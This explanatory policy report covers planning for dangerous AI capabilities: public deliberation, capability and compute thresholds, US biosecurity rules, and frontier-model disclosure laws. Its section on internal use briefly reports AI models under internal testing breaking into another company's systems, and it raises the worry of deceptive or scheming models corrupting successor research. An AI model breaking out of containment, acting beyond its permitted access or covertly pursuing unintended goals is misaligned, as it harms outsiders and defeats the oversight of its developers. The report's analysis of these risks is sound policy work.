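# Planning for sensitive AI capabilities in public: deliberation, advance disclosure and periodic review

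## What is being planned, and who decides it now

Planning for sensitive AI capabilities means deciding in advance what happens when an AI model gains an ability that could cause severe harm: who is told and when, who may use it, which safeguards apply, and who may change those arrangements later. The companies that train the models make most of these decisions today. In the United States, they have made some of them in private talks with the White House since the spring of 2026. Proposals for planning in public would involve citizens, legislators and outside scientists before the decisions are made.

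### The terms

A *sensitive capability* is an ability of an AI model that could cause severe harm if people misused it or lost control of it. The standard example is finding unknown flaws in software. According to R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026), Mozilla used Anthropic's model Claude Mythos to fix 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser. A criminal with the same model could have searched for the same flaws and used them to break in. In the life sciences, *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) points to drug-discovery software, which users can easily switch from searching for medicines to searching for new toxins. Abilities like these are called *dual use* because people can use them either to protect or to harm.

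Seger and colleagues note that only a few people, mainly pharmaceutical researchers, gain much from running drug-discovery software, while anyone can benefit from the resulting medicines. This is the reasoning behind *restricted access*, in which a developer makes a capability available only to selected users under conditions. Anthropic restricted Mythos in this way through a programme named Project Glasswing, and OpenAI restricted GPT-Rosalind, a life-sciences model, over biosecurity concerns. Restriction lasts only as long as the developer controls the model. In 2023 Meta limited the trained parameters of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and someone leaked them within about a week. The developer of an *open-weight model* publishes the parameters itself, so anyone can download them and nobody can recall them.

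A *frontier developer* is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as the clear leaders, with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI behind them. "Frontier" is a relative term, so a rule written for frontier models won't cover all the models with a dangerous ability once cheaper, older or smaller ones have it too.

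Most of these companies publish a *safety framework*, a document that lists the capabilities the company treats as dangerous and what it will do when a model has them. A *capability threshold* is the level of ability at which extra duties begin. The main companies track cyber risk, biological risk and the automation of AI research, but *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) finds that they have set their thresholds ad hoc and with little justification. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) finds that company frameworks and government rules both set out what a developer must do as capability rises, but hardly address who may then obtain the capability.

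### Who decides at present

Inside a company, one person can make the decision. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes a framework that gives the decision to the chief executive or a designee, but leaves unclear who is accountable for each risk. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) credits the leading laboratories with more safety work than any law required, but finds that their voluntary commitments fail on both legitimacy and accountability. No democratic body authorised the commitments, and no forum exists in which a laboratory must justify a safety decision.

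That verdict dates from April 2026, and government testing has grown since. *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models* (Gold, 2026) reported that in May the three companies agreed to share unreleased models with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that had by then completed more than 40 evaluations. The public can see very little of these outside checks. In June, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, administration officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments and to take down the announcement of the May agreements. By November the centre had a new name (the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence) and no permanent head. Two former officials quoted in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) said that the White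 House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office.

The White House has also intervened directly in releases. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which took them out of public use. Two weeks later OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, saying the government had requested this. On 8 July the news outlet Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. The Center for American Progress, an advocacy organisation hostile to this administration, calls the result a licensing system without a statute. These events are public record, but the Center is inferring, plausibly, that OpenAI complied because it had seen what happened to Anthropic. The Center also concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

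In August the administration finalised a framework for testing frontier models before release, under a June executive order that states it creates no mandatory licensing. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House had not released the framework. In mid-October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covers and who has access to it. (Conner also wrote the Center's article, so the two are not independent sources.) OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are setting up an industry body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, to coordinate testing and incident reports. According to Austin's *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (2026), the companies modelled it on the self-regulator of American stockbrokers. Austin objects that the stockbrokers' body works because a public agency, the Securities and Exchange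 Commission, oversees it, while the AI body would have no such overseer.

Legislatures play a small part. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report incidents but gives the state no say over release. Several bills were pending in Congress at the end of November 2026. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes one that would require a government review before release. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes another that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a system shut down. A third, the FRONTIER Act, was under revision, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* by Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026). Democrats take over both chambers in January, but Wiblin notes in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that overriding a presidential veto would take 67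 senators and 290 representatives.

### What "democratic" and "transparent" can mean

In the AI industry, "democratising" a model usually means giving more people access to it. Seger and colleagues distinguish this, along with wider participation in development and wider sharing of profits, from democratising *governance*, which means spreading influence over decisions about AI. Democratic governance can lead to restricted access, because the public may decide that few people should have something, as it has with certain medicines.

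Governance can be democratic in four senses, and a plan that claims the word should say which it has in mind:

- The public is informed: people learn what the deciders have done or intend to do.
- The public is consulted: the deciders ask for its views and remain free to set them aside.
- The public authorises: its elected representatives, or a body to which they have given the power, make the decision or lay down the rules for it.
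- The public can hold deciders to account: courts, legislatures or voters can demand reasons afterwards and impose consequences.

AI developers have informed or consulted the public without letting it decide. OpenAI informed the public about the limits on GPT-5.6 but did not consult people on them. Anthropic consulted a roughly representative group of Americans on principles for a model's behaviour, but decided itself what to do with their answers.

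*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) offers a finer scale of how much power an organisation has handed over. At level 0 the organisation decides alone. At level 1 a public process advises it. At level 2 the process produces a finished decision that takes effect unless the organisation vetoes it by a procedure fixed beforehand, and at level 3 the organisation has no veto. At level 4 the organisation commits to starting a binding process whenever a set condition occurs, and at level 5 the public process also controls its own rules. A company could publish every document it holds and remain at level 0. A higher level is not always better. Ovadya and colleagues warn that a binding process commits everyone to a poor decision if the participants are badly informed or unrepresentative.

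"Transparent" also has two senses that need separating. *Process transparency* is openness about rules, criteria, decisions and reasons, such as which models a test covers, who runs it, how long it takes, and who received early access and why. *Content transparency* would extend to the dangerous material itself, such as a working attack on a piece of software or a method for making a pathogen spread more easily. Someone can demand full process transparency without demanding any content transparency. The secrecy around the August framework concerns process, since an attacker would learn nothing from a list of the models it covers. Some material is harder to classify. For example, a detailed test of hacking ability is part of the process, but attackers may also learn from it what to practise, or a developer may use it to train its model to the test.

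### Three procedures

*Advance disclosure* means telling the public or a public body about a sensitive capability before its release or wide use. *Public deliberation* means informed discussion by citizens or their representatives that ends in a recommendation or a decision. *Periodic review* means re-examining a plan or restriction at fixed intervals or after specified events. Organisations tend to offer one of these as though it covered the other two.

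People knew about the restriction on GPT-5.6 from the first day, but disclosure alone gave nobody outside the talks an occasion to argue for a longer or shorter limit. The restriction ended twelve days later, and no public rule fixed what the model had to satisfy. A citizens' panel without advance disclosure learns of a capability only after users have it, and if the model is open-weight, a recommendation to restrict it can no longer be carried out. Even a well-timed panel reasons from the models of its own year, so its conclusions become outdated. Periodic review can update them, but reviewers can only re-examine what someone has decided and recorded, and they depend on disclosure for their facts. If no one ever asked the public whether a restriction's benefits outweighed its drawbacks, repeatedly checking whether the restriction works will not settle that question.

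The procedures can be designed to work together. Ovadya and colleagues describe a decision that is binding for two years, or until a model passes a particular benchmark, and then either expires or goes back for a new decision.

### Biology and nuclear technology as comparisons

Scientists and governments have tried most of these steps in biology. In 1975, after a voluntary pause on some experiments, scientists met at Asilomar in California to agree on conditions for splicing genes between organisms. The US National Institutes of Health turned the conditions into guidelines, which local biosafety committees with some outside members apply. The federal select agent programme registers laboratories that hold listed pathogens and toxins, and the law requires the government to review the list at least every two years. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity advises on dual-use research.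 In its best-known case, in 2011 and 2012, it considered whether journals should publish experiments that had made bird flu spread between ferrets. The Biological Weapons Convention has regular review conferences but no inspectors.

The nuclear field offers four useful comparisons. Civilian reactor licensing involves published applications and hearings that affected people can ask to join. The International Atomic Energy Agency carries out inspections. Parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty hold review conferences about every five years. The US Atomic Energy Act treats weapon-design information as classified from the moment someone produces it. The civilian side of this regime is much more open than the military side. The political scientist Robert Dahl wrote of the military side in 1953 that democratic processes "do not operate effectively with respect to atomic energy policy", because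 secrecy had left very important decisions to very few people (excerpted in Arms Control Wonk, 2016).

### The case for planning in public

How much risk to accept is a question of values. A test can estimate how much a model helps an attacker, but not how much added danger to hospitals is acceptable in exchange for faster software repair. Seger and colleagues therefore include risk thresholds among the questions on which people will differ by culture and values. The people who bear the danger have as good a claim as the engineers to decide how much is acceptable. *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box* goes further in the case of nuclear weapons, arguing that no single state's decision about them can be fully democratic because their effects cross borders. Flaws in software sold worldwide raise the same difficulty.

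The people who decide now also have interests of their own. Seger and colleagues trace the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010 largely to BP's cost-cutting, and expect AI companies under fierce competition to be prone to similar lapses. Officials may be tempted by political advantage. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that secretly grants one political party early access to a new model before an election and refuses the other. Nothing suggests that this has happened, but no published rule would prevent it. The Loop's *The democratic cost of nuclear weapons* gives a past example of the harm secrecy can do, describing it as a condition that made possible the radiological poisoning of thousands of civilians during French nuclear tests in Polynesia.

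The case for early notice and consultation is also practical. Banks, utilities and foreign governments must prepare for a capability whether or not anyone consults them, and Gold reports a month of alarm among them after Anthropic announced Mythos. Earlier notice would have given them longer to prepare, and they know things about their own weak points that a developer does not.

Opinion polls support this side, but less strongly than advocates suggest. Austin cites one in which 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards even if that slowed AI development. This is strong evidence that people want outside standards, but we can learn little from it about how the same people would decide a particular case after hearing the evidence, or which procedure they would trust to decide it.

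### The case for leaving it to experts

The classic form of this case is guardianship, which Dahl set out in a later essay on nuclear weapons. It holds that public affairs have become so complex that they call for an elite with the technical knowledge to understand them, the moral knowledge to see the public good and the will to pursue it. The technical part of this argument fits AI well. Even *Final Authority in AI Governance* (2026), which argues against giving developers the last word over what AI systems do inside other organisations, accepts that developers may be the first able to measure some catastrophic failures.

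Secrecy can also protect the people it excludes. When a model has found thousands of unrepaired flaws, attackers learn from a public debate that the flaws exist and that time is short, whereas a small group of software makers can repair many of them before that happens. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* concedes that nobody approves medicines or tests cars by secret methods, but argues that early knowledge of cyber capabilities is strategically valuable and that a government would want to keep it private anyway. Deliberation is also slow, and a panel that needs months to learn the subject may advise on a model that its developer has already replaced.

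Himmelreich (2022), in *Against “Democratizing AI”*, argues against wider participation itself. He holds that it answers no real demand for legitimation, duplicates existing institutions, and uses resources in ways that create injustices. He also considers it morally short-sighted, with popular oversights of its own, and the wrong remedy for the injustices that prompt calls for it. Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025), in *Don’t Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, reply that many sceptical arguments of this kind rest on misconceptions, though they grant that democratisation may have real drawbacks.

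Himmelreich's objections apply most strongly to consultation. They give much less support to the current arrangement, because his own remedy is to make the administrative and executive bodies that decide more democratic, and the objection that consultation duplicates their work holds only where those bodies function. A testing centre that has stopped publishing and a framework that no citizen can read do not meet that standard. Guardianship faces a similar problem because it requires disinterest as well as knowledge, and the people who know most about these models work for companies that profit from releasing them.

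## Choosing which capabilities need a plan, and when it starts

A plan for sensitive capabilities needs a rule for what it covers, and regulators and companies have used three kinds. A *list* names dangerous items, such as particular germs or experiments. A *proxy* is something easy to measure that tends to accompany danger, such as the amount of computing used to train a model or the revenue of the company that trained it. A *capability threshold* depends on tests of what the model can do. Planners must also choose whether the rule starts to apply during training, when the developer's staff begin using the model, or at release. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) treats early design choices as critical because they shape later technology and policy.

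### US rules on dual-use biology since 2012

The US government started with a list of 15 agents and toxins, including the Ebola virus, the anthrax bacterium and highly pathogenic bird flu. In March 2012 it told federal agencies to review the research they funded on them. A project needed attention if it used one of the 15 and might also produce one of seven effects, such as making the agent more transmissible or resistant to treatment. A companion policy in September 2014 gave a similar duty to the universities and institutes that do the research, using the same 15 agents and seven effects. Anyone could quickly check whether an agent was on the list, but it included no coronaviruses. An experiment that made a bat coronavirus better at infecting human cells therefore fell outside both policies.

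In 2017 the government tried a description instead. White House guidance in January and a Department of Health and Human Services framework in December covered "enhanced potential pandemic pathogens". These are pathogens that scientists have made more transmissible or more virulent, and that probably spread easily among people and cause severe disease. The description could cover a germ that nobody had thought to list, but someone had to interpret it. Funders had to refer any project they could reasonably anticipate would create, transfer or use such a pathogen. In 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that the framework gave no standard for reasonable anticipation.

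A May 2024 policy combined the two approaches. Category 1 expanded the existing list of agents and paired it with nine experimental outcomes, while Category 2 covered pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential. The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research (experiments that make a pathogen more dangerous) and gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the policy. Gillum, Knight and Vogel (2025), who studied how biosafety practitioners judged the 2024 policy, write that the government introduced it and then quickly rescinded it. The replacement came on 20 July 2026, more than ten months after the deadline.

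*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) replaces all four earlier documents. Its drafters describe it as a shift from a list-based to a risk-based approach, but it still lists seven dangerous outcomes, which are almost the same as in 2012. The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson, in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, finds most of them already in the Fink Report of 2004, an early American study of the misuse of biology. The policy does drop the list of 15 agents, and now covers any microorganism, infectious material or biological toxin that can cause disease or damage. A footnote adds mirror organisms, which scientists would build from mirror images of life's normal molecules. A list of known germs could not have included these, because none exists yet.

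Federal agencies may no longer fund research that seeks, achieves or runs a substantial risk of achieving one of the seven outcomes if the research could also have "significant negative societal consequences". Research that only might produce such an outcome goes to an independent review body, which should give its recommendation within 90 days. This time the drafters tried to define "might". A project has the potential for a dangerous outcome if scientists in the field would expect that outcome with "a non-trivial likelihood", rather than thinking it technically possible but highly unlikely.

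The rule still depends on self-reporting, because the lead scientist decides whether the work meets the definition and attests to the decision in writing. Each year the review body may audit up to a quarter of the attestations in which scientists deny any danger. If an attestation is deliberately false, the scientist or institution can lose federal life-sciences funding for up to five years. Scientists can no longer avoid review by switching to an unlisted germ, but those who want to avoid it can still persuade themselves that their work is harmless.

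Reactions to the new definition differ. ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a summary by the health department's preparedness office, presents it as one clear standard in place of "multiple, complex and subjective policies". According to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), even some scientists who want tighter regulation fear that its vague wording will complicate the rules. Wain-Hobson welcomes the room for case-by-case judgement, because no list could anticipate everything life scientists may do. These opinions are fairly easy to reconcile, since a definition broad enough to cover unforeseen experiments also leaves more open to interpretation. A broad definition can also restrict more research, and in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?*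 (2026), infectious-disease experts warn that limits on carefully regulated research could leave the country less ready for the next outbreak.

By late 2026 the policy was formally in force, but the arrangements for carrying it out were still being set up. The review body was due by 18 October and the agencies' guidance by 17 November. Research institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up their own review committees. Projects that officials have flagged as potentially dangerous stay paused until the guidance and the review body both exist, according to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice from the main federal funder of medical research.

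The policy has two gaps that matter for AI. It reaches private research only indirectly, through institutions that also take federal money, and its drafters concede that a complete ban would need new legislation. It also allows purely computational work, unless that work involves a country, institution or person on a government list of concern. A scientist may therefore use an AI model to design a more dangerous virus, and the policy applies only once a proposal includes plans to make the virus. The White House science office will convene a group to monitor the overlap of AI and biology, but Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) points out that the policy does not ban the use of AI in hazardous projects. Any restriction on the model itself has to come from AI rules.

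### Thresholds, computing power and revenue

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels of danger in each of its three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model at the High level could "amplify existing pathways to severe harm", and one at the Critical level could "introduce unprecedented new pathways to severe harm".

In cybersecurity, a High model "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations" by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. A model is Critical if it can use software tools to develop "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical ..." without human intervention. (A zero-day exploit is a working attack on a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about.)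 A model is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a general goal.

The level also determines when the safeguards must be ready. OpenAI promised in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) to have sufficient safeguards for a model with High capability before deployment, and for one with Critical capability during development as well.

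Anthropic also has two levels for chemical and biological weapons, but it defines them by who receives the help. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known types of weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it can significantly help better-equipped groups, such as expert teams with moderate resources, create novel weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes. Defining the levels this way makes them harder to test than OpenAI's cyber levels, for which evaluators can let a model attack practice systems on its own and count how many it breaks into. To measure "significant help" directly, evaluators must compare people who have the model with people who don't, without letting either group finish a weapon.

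State laws use computing power and revenue as proxies for dangerous capabilities. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained using more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations (elementary calculations). The fullest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply to developers that, together with their affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, combines computing power and revenue in much the same way and takes effect in January 2027. The European Union's AI Act uses a lower figure, 10^25 operations, and treats it as a presumption that the developer may try to rebut. A model can exceed any of these computing thresholds without having dangerous capabilities.

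### What each method misses

Lists suit things that are stable and easy to recognise. A laboratory either holds the Ebola virus or it doesn't, but a model can be anywhere from slightly to very good at finding software flaws. The closest AI equivalent is a list of areas to watch, such as OpenAI's three categories, but a danger outside those areas may go untested. OpenAI's first framework, of December 2023, also tracked persuasion, which the company decided on its own to drop from the 2025 version.

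Proxies are easy to use early. A developer knows roughly how much computing a training run will use before it begins, so the rule can apply from the first day. But this measure misses small, specialised models, such as tools for designing proteins, and it becomes less accurate as developers learn to get the same ability from less computing. It also leaves out the computing a finished model uses to work through a hard problem. California closed one loophole by counting the computing used for fine-tuning and other further training, so a developer can't stay under the threshold by splitting the work into stages.

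Revenue is an odd measure for sensitive capabilities. A laboratory with rich investors and no product could train a very powerful model and earn almost nothing, and a developer that keeps its best model for internal use has no sales from it. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggests a better trigger, based on how much a company spends each year on AI research and development or on computing. It also argues that regulators should often look at a developer's procedures and activities, such as how it guards against sabotage by insiders, because some risks don't arise from the properties of any one model.

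Capability thresholds come closest to measuring the danger itself, but what they cover depends heavily on their wording. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online critique, calls the High cyber level vague and the Critical level extremely high. It also objects that High requires "automating", since a model could make human attackers far more effective before it automated anything. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* defines the risk of cyber offence more broadly, to include significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors. A model could plausibly meet that description while staying below High, so a plan that cites "OpenAI's definition" would need to specify which document it means.

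The developer usually writes the threshold, designs the test and judges the result, and each step gives it some room to reach the answer it prefers. For example, a half-hearted test produces a low score. Scores can also rise faster than anyone can draw up a plan. According to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025 on a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model must break into practice systems, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. OpenAI sensibly said it would plan and evaluate as though each new model could reach the High level.

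The company can also change the threshold. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising its framework after GPT-6 Astra, then its next flagship model, had come close to Critical. A company that revises a threshold as a model approaches it may be responding to new evidence, which is a good reason, or may be loosening the rule to keep the model under the limit. Outsiders can tell which only if the company publishes the old and new wording, explains the change, and shows how the model would have been classified under each version.

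FedScoop's *Federal AI needs an authority ladder before agents get the keys*, an opinion piece by the consultant Gleb Tsipursky, proposes a different kind of trigger, based on what people allow a system to do. A system on the lowest rung only reads approved information and proposes actions. On the middle rung, it can also take reversible actions within a tightly limited environment. Systems on the top rung can run code in live services, reach sensitive networks or communicate with outsiders without review. Tsipursky wants independent testing and continuous monitoring in place before a system gets any of these permissions. He wrote the proposal for federal agencies buying AI, where a contracting officer can see which permissions a system has. This trigger works less well against misuse by outsiders, since a criminal can ask a model to devise an attack and then carry it out by hand.

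A plan can use these methods in sequence. Computing power or research spending can determine which developers must test, and a list can name the areas they test in. The thresholds can then determine which safeguards a model needs. A model below the computing or spending cutoff would miss both later steps, so the plan also needs a way to cover a small model when someone finds that it is dangerous.

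### Training, internal use or release

Release is a convenient starting point because its date is public. The executive order of June 2026 sets the timing of its voluntary federal review by counting back from release. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank, quotes the order as giving the government access to powerful new models "for a period of up to 30 days" before developers plan to share them with other trusted partners.

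A developer's staff may have been using a model for some time before its release. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues put the usual period at weeks or months in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*. Anthropic's Mythos Preview was available inside the company for at least six weeks before its announcement. Developers may never release some models. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources to report that some employees fear certain models are too powerful ever to release. A plan that starts at release would never start for such a model.

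Toh (2026) argues in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, a Brennan Center for Justice brief, that safeguards must cover risky internal uses of advanced models as well as public releases. The argument had become stronger in July 2026, when OpenAI models undergoing an internal test broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* describes three ways an unreleased model can do harm. First, its actions may harm people outside the company. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compares this to an aircraft that crashes on a test flight and kills people on the ground. Second, staff often work with versions that lack the public model's guardrails, and a malicious employee or a thief could misuse one. Third, developers use their models to write much of the code for the next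 generation, so a faulty or deceptive model could distort the research behind its successor without anyone noticing. The third risk is the most speculative, and the article presents it as a worry rather than a finding.

OpenAI has largely accepted the need for safeguards at this stage. In August it committed, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), to stronger monitoring and containment across all stages of training. Its later *Managing frontier AI risk* sets out containment during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse at release. According to Constantin, the new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead. A rival that did no such monitoring would avoid that overhead, which is a reason to require monitoring through a common rule rather than leave it to each company.

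Lawmakers have found internal use hard to define. Kwon and Casper (2026) compared frontier AI regulations enacted or proposed in 2025 and found that they varied widely in whether they covered internal use. Some applied only to external deployment, and others exempted research and development without making clear where research ends and everyday use begins. Even a law that clearly covers internal use may not specify which changes to a model make the rule apply again.

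Several proposals try to avoid that boundary problem:

- *AI Behind Closed Doors (2025)* would extend safety frameworks explicitly to internal use. Before staff used a model, the developer would have to test it for scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of goals its developers did not intend, and would then give employees different levels of access according to need.
- The America First Policy Institute would require disclosure of any system at or above the state of the art, whatever its stage of development, with a classified federal test to fix the level.
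- Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public*, would let companies use only publicly released models for their own AI research. Reading from a chart by the evaluation group METR, he estimates that Anthropic's internal models stayed about five points ahead of its public ones on a capability index between late February and late September 2026.

Brinton's rule would be easy to state and would remove the secret lead that worries him. But it would also give a developer a strong reason to release a dangerous model so they could use it for research, which would defeat the purpose of restricted access. Disclosure at any stage does not create that incentive, although the Institute's version, like other rules for frontier models, would miss weaker models.

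In the chart that Brinton uses, METR's researchers dated each internal model from the day most Anthropic employees could use it. That date is a practical trigger for a plan because a company can record it and an auditor can check it. But it would come too late for a dangerous experiment by a small team, so a plan could apply Tsipursky's ladder inside the developer and add an earlier trigger. This could be the first time anyone gives the model access to outside networks or the ability to run code unattended.

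Starting at training would cover all of this, but planners would know very little, because nobody can test a model that does not exist and a developer's forecast of its abilities may be wrong. Officials can still settle in advance who will decide, what evidence they will need and which measures will be available, and then choose a measure once they have test results. *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus* (Hodgson, Horton and Malone, 2025), a study for the research institute RAND, recommends that governments set up a framework for decisions about AI cyberattacks even though no one knows exactly when the capabilities will arrive or what they will be.

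### When each rule would have started a plan for GPT-6 Astra

The dates for GPT-6 Astra differ by more than two years, depending on the rule.

| Rule | Starting date for Astra | What planners would have known |
|---|---|---|
| A list of areas to watch | December 2023, with OpenAI's first framework | Some future model might be dangerous in cybersecurity |
| Computing power and revenue, as in California | Start of training, or January 2026 if training had already begun | A very large model was coming |
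| High, on the assumption that each new model could reach it | December 2025 | OpenAI's test scores were rising fast |
| Critical, once OpenAI could not rule it out | Early August 2026 | Astra's own test results |
| Critical, once OpenAI had confirmed it | By 3 September 2026 | OpenAI's safety overview |

A list like those used in biology would not have triggered a plan for Astra. No one could have listed the model before it existed, and the 2026 biology policy mostly does not cover computational work.

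The Californian date applies only if Astra's training exceeded 10^26 operations, which is likely for a flagship model of 2026. OpenAI's revenue had exceeded the legal threshold long before. The same rule would have applied to the company's other very large models, so the date does not indicate what made Astra different.

OpenAI's December 2025 choice would have given the most useful warning, nearly nine months before the September safety overview. But the company was preparing for High, and Astra turned out to be Critical, which requires safeguards during development. A plan written for High would have had protections ready for release but might have had none during development. Planners who prepare for the next level should therefore also work out what they would do if the model reached the level above it.

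In early August OpenAI announced that it could no longer rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. "Cannot rule out" is a better trigger than proof because the developer then has to show that a model is safe enough before going without the extra safeguards. But OpenAI had to build the model before it could test it and reach that conclusion, so part of the development had passed before the rule for Critical models could apply. Waiting for confirmation would have delayed the plan by about four more weeks. By then, according to FedScoop, Astra was OpenAI's first broadly deployed model at the Critical level.

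Four weeks is too short to consult anyone outside the company and its government contacts, but nine months would have been enough. Starting early would also have meant planning for GPT-5.6 Sol and other models that never went beyond High. That extra work is modest if the early plan requires the developer only to test, keep records and prepare, and lets it delay expensive safeguards until a test result justifies them.

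## Telling the public before a capability arrives

Advance notice of a sensitive capability gives people outside the company time to prepare for it, and sometimes time to object. OpenAI voluntarily gave 27 days' notice that GPT-6 Astra might be able to attack well-defended computer systems without human help. US state laws on frontier models let a developer publish its safety findings on the day it releases a model. The European Union's code of practice asks for an earlier report, but the report goes to a regulator.

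### What a useful notice contains

A notice is useful if its readers can act on it. The head of computer security at a hospital can't do much with the news that AI is getting better at hacking. To decide whether to bring forward repairs, hire staff or ask for access to the model, she would need to know:

- what the developer expects the model to do, in terms specific enough to plan around, such as writing working attacks on up-to-date browsers without help;
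- what the evidence is, who gathered it and how sure the developer is;
- which safeguards the developer plans, and which of them already work;
- who will have access first, who will have it later, and how the developer will choose them;
- what the developer has not yet decided, and which date or test result will settle it;
- where to send a response, by when, and what the developer will do with it.

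A company can put the first four items in a press release. The last two matter most for planning in public, because readers who don't know what is still undecided can't tell whether it is worth replying. Civilian reactor licensing gives people both notice and a chance to respond.

Early notices will sometimes be wrong because developers write them before they have finished testing. Developers can limit the damage by stating how confident they are and by publishing a follow-up, even if the model turns out weaker than feared. Without a follow-up, people keep preparing for something that may never come, and they have less reason to believe the next warning.

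### The duties now in law

Four texts contain most of the disclosure duties considered here. California's SB 53, reproduced in the online archive AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), is much narrower than the bill the state's governor vetoed in 2024. A California State Assembly analysis called it "a very light-touch approach". The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* closely follows SB 53. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, New York's governor signed the original act in December 2025 and the amended version in March 2026.

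The third text is the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315. The governor signed it on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The fourth is the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which companies may sign as a way to comply with the EU's AI Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code as voluntary.

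| | Who is told | When | What may stay out of public view | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force | The public; the state Office of Emergency Services | Safety report by the time of release; internal-use summaries every three months or on another reasonable schedule; incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | Trade secrets and details that would harm cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or that another law protects; all incident and internal-use reports | $1 million per violation |
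| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The public; an office in the Department of Financial Services | As in California, but the office must agree to any other schedule, and incidents are due within 72 hours | As in California | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027, with some duties from 2028 | The public; the state emergency management agency; for incidents, also the attorney general | As in New York | As in California, and unredacted audit reports | $1 million, then $3 million, in the engrossed bill |
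| EU Code of Practice, voluntary | The European Commission's AI Office; sometimes the public | Model report before the model goes on the market; incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | Everything except a high-level summary, which companies publish only when needed to reduce risks | None in the Code; under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

In all three states, a frontier developer must publish a transparency report "before, or concurrently with" the deployment of a new or substantially modified model. The report includes details such as the release date, intended uses and any restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments and the results, and say how much outside evaluators were involved. Illinois requires these summaries to be machine-readable. A company can comply by publishing all of this on the morning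 of release. Customers can then use the report to decide whether to adopt the model, but it is too late for anyone to debate whether or how the company should release it.

The laws' definition of "deploy" may delay the report further. It excludes giving a model to a third party mainly for help developing or evaluating it. Much early access to sensitive capabilities goes to selected partners who both use the model and report back on it, and the laws don't define when such a programme stops being evaluation. A developer could therefore argue that it can give the model to hundreds of outsiders before the report is due.

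The risk summaries also cover only "catastrophic risk", which the states define as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. For hacking, the definition covers attacks that a model carries out with no meaningful human oversight. Read literally, it leaves out attacks in which a criminal uses a model to find a flaw and then directs the attack himself. OpenAI reports on that kind of misuse anyway, but under the state definitions other companies could leave it out.

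### What reaches the state but not the public

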